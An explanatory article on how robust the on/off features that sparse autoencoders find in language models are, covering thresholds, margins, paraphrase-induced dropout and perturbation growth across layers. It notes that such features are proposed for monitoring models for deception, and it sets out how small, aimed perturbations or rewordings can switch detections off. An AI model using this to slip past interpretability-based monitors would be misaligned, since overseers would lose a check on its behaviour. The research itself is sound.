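# Robustness of discrete internal features in deep neural networks

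## What it means for a network to detect something

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Researchers who study these networks' internals often report that part of a network "detects" a property of the input, such as French text, a curve at a certain angle, or a mention of bad weather. Such a detection consists of a number, computed from hundreds or thousands of other numbers, and a rule that counts it as "on" when it is large enough. A detection is robust to the extent that it stays "on", and "on" keeps the same meaning, when something disturbs the input or the numbers inside the network.

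This matters to anyone who explains a network through its detections or monitors them for signs of trouble. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists such monitoring among the uses of a good breakdown of a network into parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeats a more ambitious hope, that a complete list of what a model represents could one day support a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. Such a guarantee would be worth little if rewording a prompt could change the list.

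### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most of the direct evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as adding to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Both take the stream as input and add their result back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

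An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one input and one position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is typical, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. These numbers vary continuously rather than being either on or off.

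### Features as directions

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to stand for one property of the input, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that touch it, and get a model that behaves identically. There is more reason to expect it inside an MLP layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for these numbers. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable property, but many don't. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

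The usual way out is to look for directions instead of single neurons. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations. If feature *i* has direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the activation h is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

To read off a feature, we take the dot product of h with a suitable direction (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The dot product is large when h points along that direction and zero when the two are at right angles. There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards defining features as the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admit that this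 is slightly circular.

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly orthogonal, because their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. An active feature then interferes with others by producing a weak false signal along their directions. Networks can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single procedure can recover the strength of every feature to a stated accuracy. They also caution against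 inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several things. If two orthogonal features, each on its own neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions are still orthogonal.

### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model in advance, so researchers estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. This set is called a dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. A dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, treat a latent as a candidate for analysis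 with no guarantee that it matches a concept, and Shi and colleagues use the term with the same caution.

The calculation begins with the encoder, which gives every latent a score:

sᵢ = uᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here uᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned constant. A selection rule then turns most of the scores into zeros and leaves a short list of non-zero values zᵢ. Finally the decoder adds up the directions dᵢ of the latents that remain, each multiplied by its value, together with a fixed offset c:

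ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all of these quantities so that the reconstruction ĥ comes close to h while few latents are active.

SAEs differ mainly in their selection rule. The oldest rule in common use is the ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Bricken and colleagues combined it with a penalty on the total size of the values, to keep the list short. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a toy example to explain that a score can be low but still positive when the property is absent, so a cut at zero lets false positives through. Lowering the constant bᵢ removes them, but it also lowers the value of every true detection. This happens because, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a ReLU encoder uses the same threshold to determine whether a latent fires and as the zero point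 for measuring how strongly it fires.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU rule separates deciding whether a latent is active from measuring how strongly. Each latent has its own learned threshold θᵢ. Scores below θᵢ become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of TopK in which the encoder keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents and makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a hybrid that ranks scores across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs.

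### From a sentence to a list

An SAE with 16,384 latents scores the activation at the last word of the sentence "The ferry to Calais is late because of a storm". Six latents are of interest, and the other 16,378 all score below −1. The sentence, labels and numbers in this example are invented.

| Latent, by its label | Score | JumpReLU threshold | Value under ReLU | Value under TopK (k = 3) | Value under JumpReLU |
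|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad weather | 6.2 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| travel delays | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| France | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| causes and reasons | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| military assault | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| sports results | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps "bad weather", "travel delays" and "France". The decoder then adds 6.2 times the first direction, 3.1 times the second, 1.4 times the third and the offset, which gives a result near the original activation. JumpReLU drops "France" and keeps "causes and reasons". ReLU keeps both, along with a faint "military assault" that presumably comes from the other sense of "storm". In practice each rule has its own trained dictionary, so the scores would differ too, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of the cut. Whether this network "detects France" at the word "storm" therefore depends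 on where the cut is.

A detection is the on/off reading that comes from comparing a continuous score with a threshold or with other scores. Suppose that the writer changes "because of" to "owing to", and that this raises the score of causes and reasons from 1.3 to 1.5 while France stays at 1.4. Under TopK, France switches off, although its own score has not changed. Huang and colleagues make the same point about real TopK dictionaries, where a latent can stop being active because others outrank it. Their encoder also applies a ReLU after the ranking, so a latent among the top *k* still goes to zero if its score is not positive. Gao and colleagues consider this case negligible for reasonable values of *k*, but Huang and colleagues find that the *k*th largest score is often negative once *k* grows.

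Robustness depends on the margin, which is the distance between the score and the point where the reading would flip, and on how far a given disturbance moves the score. A high score alone, such as 6.2 for bad weather, does not show that a reading is robust. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, multiplying a latent's encoder weights, constant and threshold by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten raises that score to 62 but leaves the active latents and the reconstructions unchanged. Many SAEs rule out this rescaling by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Even then, a latent with large encoder weights can have a high score and be easy to switch off, because a change δ in the activation shifts the score by uᵢ · δ.

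### Three questions about a disturbance

When something disturbs the ferry sentence, or the activation at its last word, we can ask three separate questions: whether the on/off reading flips, whether the network's later processing changes, and whether the reading still matches the meaning of the input. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The SAE, which is separate from the network, determines whether a latent is on or off. In ordinary operation, the network's later layers receive h, not the list of latents, and the threshold of 1.6 for France exists only in the SAE. When a tiny change in h switches the France latent off, the later layers' computation may therefore barely change.

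The model's output can also change without any latent switching on or off. The reconstruction ĥ only approximates h, and later layers also receive the part of h that it leaves out, so a disturbance to that part can affect the output. Bricken and colleagues therefore want a useful decomposition to explain both when each feature is active and what it does to later layers, and want the two explanations to be consistent. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Being able to read a feature's value from an activation ranks well below evidence that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and does not establish that it would.

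If the sentence's meaning changes, as in "The ferry to Calais is on time despite a storm", and the travel delays latent stays on, its reading is stable but wrong. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, build their definition of robustness around this kind of mismatch. They distinguish the model, which maps text to activations, from the SAE, which maps activations to latents, and compare the result with a hypothetical true mapping from text to meaning. A mismatch occurs when texts with similar meanings produce very different latents, or when texts with unrelated meanings produce similar ones. Because nobody can compute the true mapping, Li and colleagues instead count the tokens that must change to turn one text into the other, assuming that small edits shift meaning only slightly. That assumption is reasonable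 on average, but a few edits were enough to change the ferry from late to on time.

Not every flip is a failure, because some rarely active latents may encode details of wording or grammar that a paraphrase removes, as Huang and colleagues point out. If the latent labelled "causes and reasons" actually tracks the phrase "because of", it should switch off when that phrase is removed, and the mistake is in the label. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, distinguishes a latent from its label by using "feature" for the numbers and "concept" for a description in words.

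### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to an input or an activation to see what else changes. Editing the input makes the network recompute everything from the edited token onwards, so the resulting activations are all ones that some text produces. But the experimenter has little control over how far the activation moves or in which direction. Adding a vector δ directly to the activation h at one layer, then running the remaining layers, gives exact control over both. However, h + δ may be a vector that no text would produce, and the experiment would then describe the network in a state it never enters. Another reason Li and colleagues prefer to edit inputs is that an attacker can change a prompt far more easily than a model's internal numbers.

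Perturbations also differ in how the experimenter chooses them. Random perturbations come from a noise distribution, without regard to the detection under test. The noise is usually added to the activation, but *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds it to the scores just before the selection rule acts. Natural perturbations are changes that occur in ordinary use, such as the paraphrases of Huang and colleagues. The experimenter finds adversarial perturbations by searching for the most damaging change within a size limit, and Li and colleagues set that limit at a single token.

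In 4,096 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically shifts a latent's score by about one sixty-fourth (one over the square root of 4,096) as much as a step of the same length along the encoder weights. A latent can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even though a small adversarial change would alter its score substantially. Paraphrases cause shifts that are neither aimed at a particular latent nor spread evenly over all directions, so the only way to know how much of a given shift lies along a latent's encoder weights is to measure it.

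## Thresholds and margins at a single layer

A detection that clears its threshold by 0.3 will flip if a disturbance lowers its score by more than 0.3. At a single layer, we can calculate exactly how far a disturbance can move the score, because the score is a linear function of the activation.

### The distance to the threshold

Consider a detector with weights w that reads "on" when w · x, its score for the activation x, exceeds a threshold t. (For a latent in a sparse autoencoder, w stands for the encoder weights uᵢ, x for the activation h, and t for θᵢ − bᵢ, the threshold less the constant.) Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w · δ. This equals |w| |δ| cos φ, where |w| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors and φ is the angle between them. For a given length, the score falls furthest when δ points directly against w, and it then falls by |w| |δ|. The shortest perturbation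 that brings the score down to the threshold therefore has length

margin = (w · x − t) / |w|

The activations whose score is exactly t form a flat boundary. From here on, "margin" means the distance from x to that boundary, in the units of the activation, and "gap" means the difference between a score and its threshold.

The amount by which a score clears its threshold and the margin can rank detections differently. In the ferry example, "bad weather" cleared its JumpReLU threshold by 4.7 and "causes and reasons" by only 0.3. If their encoder weights had lengths 9.4 and 0.3, the margins would be 0.5 and 1, so "causes and reasons" would be harder to switch off. The rescaling that raised a latent's score tenfold in the previous section does not change its margin.

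*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on image classifiers from this formula. A deep classifier is not linear, so the algorithm replaces it with a linear approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, the resulting perturbation was on average 0.19% as long as the image.

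### Random and aligned perturbations

Most of a random perturbation goes into directions that don't affect the detector's score. If δ has length r and a random direction in d dimensions, we can split it into d perpendicular components, one of them along w. The squares of the components add up to r², and since all directions are equally likely, each square averages r²/d. The component along w is therefore typically about r/√d. If w has length 1, the score changes by the same amount.

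With d = 4,096 and a margin of 1, random noise of length 20 has a component along w that closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20/64, or about 0.31. The noise flips the detection only if it lowers the score by more than 1, or 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about 0.07% of the time. A push directly against w flips it every time once its length exceeds 1. Random noise must have length 64 to flip it 16% of the time, and noise of any length flips it at most half the time, because half of all random directions raise the score.

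Noise is more likely to change a long list of detections than any single detection in it. If 16,000 inactive latents were each a distance of 1 below their thresholds, the same noise of length 20 would switch on about 11 of them on average.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a general version of this result for linear classifiers with any number of classes. The attacker looks for the worst push within a random subspace of m dimensions, which amounts to random noise when m is 1 and to a full adversarial attack when m equals d. With high probability, the push has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one that works, or about ten times as long when m is 1% of d. Similar bounds hold for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries are flat enough, and in experiments the estimates closely matched the behaviour of deep image classifiers.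 *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports the same √d scaling for linear classifiers under both kinds of noise, provided that the weight vector is random.

### On/off patterns in ReLU networks

Each node in a ReLU network also has a threshold, at zero. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel et al., 2020) treats such a network as a combination of a discrete system and a continuous one. The discrete system describes which inputs activate each node, and the continuous system describes how strongly they activate it.

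The team turned each system into a classifier, one layer at a time. For the discrete system, they estimated the class probabilities at each node by counting how often training examples of each class switched it on. For the continuous system, they used the distribution of the node's activation values. They then combined the estimates from all the nodes in the layer. *Using Summary Layers to Probe Neural Network Behaviour* (Davel, 2020) reports that every sufficiently large network had a layer at which either classifier was about as accurate as the network itself.

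The on/off patterns also change with depth. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on 55,000 small images of either handwritten digits or clothing, and wrote each layer's on/off states as a string of ones and zeros. With 100 nodes per layer, nearly every image had its own string in the first layer. In the last few layers of the deeper networks, the images of each class produced only one or two different strings. The digit networks of this width classified 97.8% to 98.2% of new images correctly, and images of different digits never shared a string. With 20 nodes per layer, they sometimes did, and in one case four unusual fives had the same string as 3,221 threes.

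On/off states can thus hold enough information to sort inputs into ten classes. This does not show that the states are robust, because inputs can share a string of states even when their nodes are close to switching. A ReLU node's output barely changes when it drops from just above zero to zero, whereas a latent in a JumpReLU dictionary loses at least the value of its threshold when it switches off.

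In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) came closer to a discrete system for language models by training sparse autoencoders and transcoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1. (A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a component's output from its input.) They did this because many ordinary latents are interpretable only when they fire strongly. For example, one latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, fired inside Python documentation when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but in all sorts of contexts when it was lower. Weak activation of such a latent is therefore doubtful evidence that its feature is present, even without any perturbation.

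Making the latents binary raised their average interpretability score but worsened the reconstruction. It also produced latents that fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. Ordinary latents scored slightly higher once firing frequency was taken into account. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the uninterpretable information in weak firings had moved into the very frequent latents. However, after fine-tuning, the binary version recognised labelled concepts better than the ordinary one at three of the four layers tested (67.8 to 60.4 at layer 9, for example), and worse at the earliest layer.

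### When a rival outranks a latent

Under TopK the cut moves with the scores of a latent's rivals, so the distance to it takes a different formula.

*DeepFool* supplies one, since an image classifier picks the class with the highest score. Applied to two latents *i* and *j*, the formula of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives the distance at which *j* catches up with *i*:

(sᵢ − sⱼ) / |uᵢ − uⱼ|

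The divisor is now the length of the difference between the two sets of encoder weights. In the ferry example, "France" took the last place under TopK with a score of 1.4, ahead of "causes and reasons" with 1.3. If their encoder weights have length 1 and are at right angles, the distance is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. If they instead point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.9, the distance grows to about 0.22, because most disturbances then raise or lower both scores together.

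A selected latent can lose its place on the list only if at least one unselected latent overtakes it. The size of the smallest disturbance that lets any unselected latent do so is therefore a safe radius, because no smaller disturbance can push the selected latent off the list. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents with *k* = 128, any of the 12,160 unselected latents could determine this radius.

### What paraphrases do at the cut

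Huang and colleagues tested how often paraphrasing a text removes latents in this way. They used feature sensitivity, a measure that Tian and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. Huang's team trained TopK autoencoders on 10 million activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model with a residual stream of 768 numbers. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked by hand that each one kept the original meaning.

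The decline Huang and colleagues found was mostly in rare latents, which they define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Going from a dictionary of 3,072 latents with *k* = 32 to one of 12,288 with *k* = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. For common latents, active on at least half of activations, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. Because width and *k* rose together in this comparison, they also trained autoencoders for every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, with three training runs each. Averaged over the widths, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.645 at *k* = 32, 0.591 at *k* = 64 and 0.497 at *k* = 128. Averaged over *k*, it stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at all three widths.

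Reconstruction improved as *k* rose from 32 to 128, with the mean squared error at width 12,288 falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Anyone who chooses *k* by reconstruction alone will therefore tend to choose a dictionary with less reliable rare latents. These latents are probably less reliable because a larger *k* puts the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. The share of inputs on which the last selected score and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% to 27% to 54%.

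If crowding is the cause, the latents that drop out should be those nearest the cut. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by their gap to the cut. In the group nearest the cut, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase. The rate fell with each group, to 44.7% in the fifth and 0.6% in the farthest. In one example, a sentence about the band BIGBANG, the last of the 128 selected latents had a gap of 0.022. It fell to rank 155 when the paraphrase described the band as surpassing language barriers instead of transcending language.

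These rates probably overstate how many working detections disappear. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 paraphrase pairs. This suggests that they include every latent on the list, even those with scores at or below zero, which the ReLU then switches off. Huang and colleagues report that a substantial share of the candidates in their audit of dropped latents had such scores.

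They also report how well the gap predicts dropout without sorting latents into groups, using a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one that stayed. A value of 0.5 means that the gap is no help, and 1 means that it separates the two perfectly. At layer 8 the AUROC was 0.728. At the other layers tested it was:

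| Layer of GPT-2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.747 |

The gap therefore predicts dropout at every depth, and somewhat better in earlier layers. The eight group rates alone would imply an AUROC of about 0.90 at layer 8, so the reported 0.728 presumably comes from a different set of cases. The reported value is the safer one to use. Huang and colleagues did not divide the gaps by the lengths of the encoder weights, which would give the true margin, and nobody has yet shown whether that margin would predict dropout better.

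Three features of the set-up limit how far the results extend. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before measuring sensitivity, but the autoencoders were trained on single tokens, so the measured vectors do not occur at any position in the network. The analysis also excluded nearly three quarters of the latents in the largest dictionary, the most specialised ones, because they fired on fewer than 0.5% of activations. Finally, the dictionaries were trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with 10 billion for Quirke and colleagues. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the sensitivity of rare latents at width 12,288 fell from 0.793 after 200,000 tokens to 0.585 after 10 million.

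### Training latents to keep their places

Huang and colleagues tried to widen the gap at the cut by adding a penalty for narrow gaps. The penalty halved the share of near-ties, to 26.8%, but reconstruction error quadrupled and the sensitivity of rare latents fell to 0.428. Although a small gap is a good predictor that a latent will drop out, widening every gap does not stop latents from dropping out.

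Their own method, pairwise rank stabilisation, acts on the order of the scores instead. For each latent active on the original text, training adds a penalty unless the latent's score on the paraphrase exceeds, by a small margin, a smoothed average of the scores just below the cut. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings. On 1,712 new paraphrase pairs, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, while reconstruction error increased only from 0.880 to 0.888. The share of near-ties did not fall. The untreated dictionaries scored 0.585 on one set of texts and 0.467 on the other, a difference about as large as the method's effect, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used.

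Some of the gain may come from latents that fire more readily on any text. Before the repair, 69.0% of active rare latents stayed on for a true paraphrase, and 45.2% were on for a paraphrase of some unrelated text. After the repair, the figures were 75.5% and 50.7%. The difference, which is the part specific to meaning, grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 points. Huang and colleagues describe false positives on unrelated text as low, but most of the rise in sensitivity appears to be unspecific.

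The repair also had mixed results on other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where 74.4% of inputs had a near-tie at the cut, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.929 to 0.946. In Gemma 2 9B, where 18.6% of inputs had one, sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method can help more where near-ties are common. But Qwen's rare latents were far more stable than Gemma's even before the repair, despite its many near-ties, so the share of near-ties doesn't show which model has more reliable latents. The team warns against comparing this share across models because each autoencoder scores latents on its own scale.

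The penalty also treats every dropout as an error, even for the rare latents that should track wording. Huang and colleagues do not establish whether the latents that drop out represent concepts a person would miss.

### Separate thresholds, and what "confident" should mean

With JumpReLU, whether a latent fires does not depend on other latents, so its margin is exactly (w · x − t)/|w|. But the threshold need not fall at a natural boundary between a feature's presence and absence. In the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, training moves the threshold to the point where the reconstruction error from dropping the weakest activations balances a fixed penalty for each active latent, and nothing in this objective favors a wide margin.

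Latents near their thresholds are in fact fragile here too. Huang and colleagues took a public JumpReLU autoencoder for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B and followed 9,174 cases of a latent being active on a text. Their results, sorted by the gap between score and threshold on the original text, were:

| Gap on the original text | Average gap, original | Average gap, paraphrase | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
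| under 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.34 | 61.8% |
| 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 48.5% |
| 0.55 to 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 28.6% |
| 1.41 to 3.13 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 11.3% |
| 3.13 to 7.58 | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.8% |
| over 7.58 | 16.46 | 15.50 | 1.5% |

Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a score could not produce the top row, because it never switches off more than half of the latents. Paraphrasing lowered the scores on average in every row, probably in part because of selection. A latent enters the sample only if it was on for the original wording, so the sample includes many latents that this wording had barely lifted over the threshold.

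Huang and colleagues give a formula that allows for such a drift. If a latent's gap is m, and paraphrasing changes the gap by an amount that follows a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the probability of dropout is

Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The random-noise example is the special case with m = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 20/64, which gives Φ(−3.2), or 0.07%. For paraphrases μ is negative, so a latent needs a larger gap to be equally safe.

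The formula also underestimates how often latents with large gaps drop out. Bell curves that fit the third and fourth rows of the table have spreads between about 1 and 1.4. With shifts of that size, a latent more than 7.58 above its threshold would almost never drop out, but 1.5% of them did. Some of these latents may have been responding to a particular word that the paraphrase replaced, in which case the score could fall below the threshold however high it had been.

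A detection should be called confident if its score is far from the threshold compared with the shifts that expected disturbances cause. For paraphrases, those shifts need to be measured on real paraphrases, including how often a high score collapses. For an attacker who can change the activation directly, only the margin matters. In 4,096 dimensions, the same detector with a margin of 1 is confident against random noise of length 20 but has no protection against a push of length 2 aimed at the threshold.

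## How disturbances shrink or grow across layers

The margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that can flip a detection, measured at the layer where the detector reads the activation. Disturbances often enter earlier, for instance when someone rewords a prompt, and every layer in between changes their size and direction. A disturbance too small to flip a detection at layer 2 may grow enough to flip one at layer 20, or it may fade away.

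### Multiplying by the Jacobian

Suppose that a layer turns an activation h into F(h). The layer's Jacobian J is a table of numbers that gives the rate at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ / ∂hⱼ

A small disturbance δ changes the layer's output by approximately Jδ. The next layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, so after n layers the disturbance is approximately

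Jₙ … J₂ J₁ δ

If each layer makes the disturbance 1.1 times as long, it will be about 45 times as long after 40 layers. If each layer multiplies its length by 0.9, only about 1.5% of it will remain. If a detector after the last layer has a margin of 1, an early disturbance of length 0.022 could flip the detection in the first network. In the second, the disturbance would need a length of about 68, which may be too large for the approximation to hold.

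A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is J = I + A, where A describes how the layer's output responds to a change in its input. A small disturbance δ therefore becomes δ + Aδ. If the output doesn't respond to the disturbance, Aδ is zero and δ passes through unchanged. To shrink δ, the layer must add a change that points against it. For example, scaling δ by 0.9 requires Aδ = −0.1δ.

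A single growth factor per layer is a simplification, because most layers stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, a layer might double disturbances along one direction and halve them along a perpendicular one. If two such layers in a row stretch the same direction, a disturbance along it becomes four times as long. If the second layer instead shrinks the direction that the first one stretches, the disturbance returns to its original length.

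Something similar seems to happen in trained language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports measurements on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Training made individual layers more sensitive to disturbances, but the directions that consecutive layers stretch became less aligned, so the whole stack stretched disturbances only moderately. The measurements used short texts and few prompts, but they illustrate why multiplying the largest stretch of every layer can greatly overstate how fragile a network is.

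### Order and chaos in random networks

In a network with random weights, the typical growth of a disturbance depends on a few statistics of those weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived the relationship with a mean-field theory, which treats the inputs to the nodes of a wide layer as draws from a bell curve. If the layers have N nodes each and weights with variance σ²/N, a small random disturbance grows at each layer by an average factor of

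χ = σ² × the average of φ′(z)²

where φ′(z) is the slope of the nonlinear function at a node whose input is z. This factor applies to the squared length of the disturbance, so the length itself grows by about √χ. The growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9 in the earlier example correspond to χ = 1.21 and χ = 0.81.

When χ is below 1, the network is in the so-called ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart until their similarity settles at a fixed value. In simulations by Poole and colleagues, the similarity typically took about 20 layers to settle.

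Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how far information travels through such networks. In the ordered phase, the remaining difference between two inputs (one minus their correlation) shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every ξ layers, where

ξ = −1 / ln χ

With χ = 0.81, ξ is about 4.7 layers, and it grows without limit as χ approaches 1. The team then trained networks of many depths to classify small images, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. χ also governs the training gradients, which vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

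An ordered network withstands every small disturbance, but it would be a poor detector because its activations for "The ferry to Calais is late" would converge with those for a soup recipe as well as those for a paraphrase. A chaotic network keeps the activations for the sentence and the recipe apart, but it also magnifies the difference between the sentence and its paraphrase. A network near χ = 1 avoids both extremes but still doesn't distinguish small differences that matter from those that don't.

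The theory describes networks before training. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) gives a version for transformers, also before training. Training can make a layer shrink disturbances around some activations and stretch them around others, which we wouldn't expect from random weights.

### A map that restores values

A simple function shows how stretching and shrinking can work together. Let x be a score that is 0 when a feature is clearly absent and 1 when it is clearly present, and suppose that each layer replaces x with

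f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are. Other values move away from 0.5 and towards the nearer end:

| Start | After 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 |

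For a single score, the Jacobian is the slope of the function, 6x(1 − x), which is 0 at scores of 0 and 1 and reaches 1.5 at the boundary, 0.5. Differences between scores shrink where the slope is less than 1, which is below about 0.21 and above about 0.79, and grow in between. A score that has dropped from 1 to 0.9 returns to 0.998 after two layers. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51, on either side of the boundary, move to 0.08 and 0.92 after ten layers, so a difference of 0.02 grows to about 0.85.

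Restoration is especially useful when disturbances arrive at every layer. Suppose something lowers the score by 0.05 before each layer acts. If the layers only copied the score, it would fall from 1 to 0.5 after ten layers. With the restoring function, it settles at about 0.99, however many layers follow. But a repeated drop of 0.1 is slightly more than the function can undo, so the score falls to 0 after enough layers.

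The function affects a disturbance in the same way as a real change. If noise moves a score from 0.52 to 0.48, the following layers move it to 0, and the wrong value is then as stable as a correct one. The function also discards information about strength, since scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both end up near 1. If a network's task depends on how bad the weather is, and not only on whether it is bad, the network can't apply this function to that feature at every layer.

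### Activation plateaus

If trained networks do something similar, moving an activation slightly should barely affect later layers, and moving it further should eventually cause an abrupt change. An activation plateau is a region around a real activation where small perturbations barely change later layers. The steep stretch between two plateaus is a boundary.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for this pattern in the OLMo and Qwen2 families of language models, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token, and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

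A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

For each of 50 values of α, they put the mixed activation into the model, ran the remaining layers and measured the distance between the resulting final activation and the first prompt's final activation. They divided this distance by its value at α = 1, so every curve ended at 1.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". The output hardly changed over the first part of the path, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier found curves of this shape in GPT-2. For a pair of prompts about an old book that ended in "mist" and "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that prompts this similar probably share a region. Because every curve ends at 1, its shape doesn't show how large the total change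 was, so a straight line is consistent with a small change.

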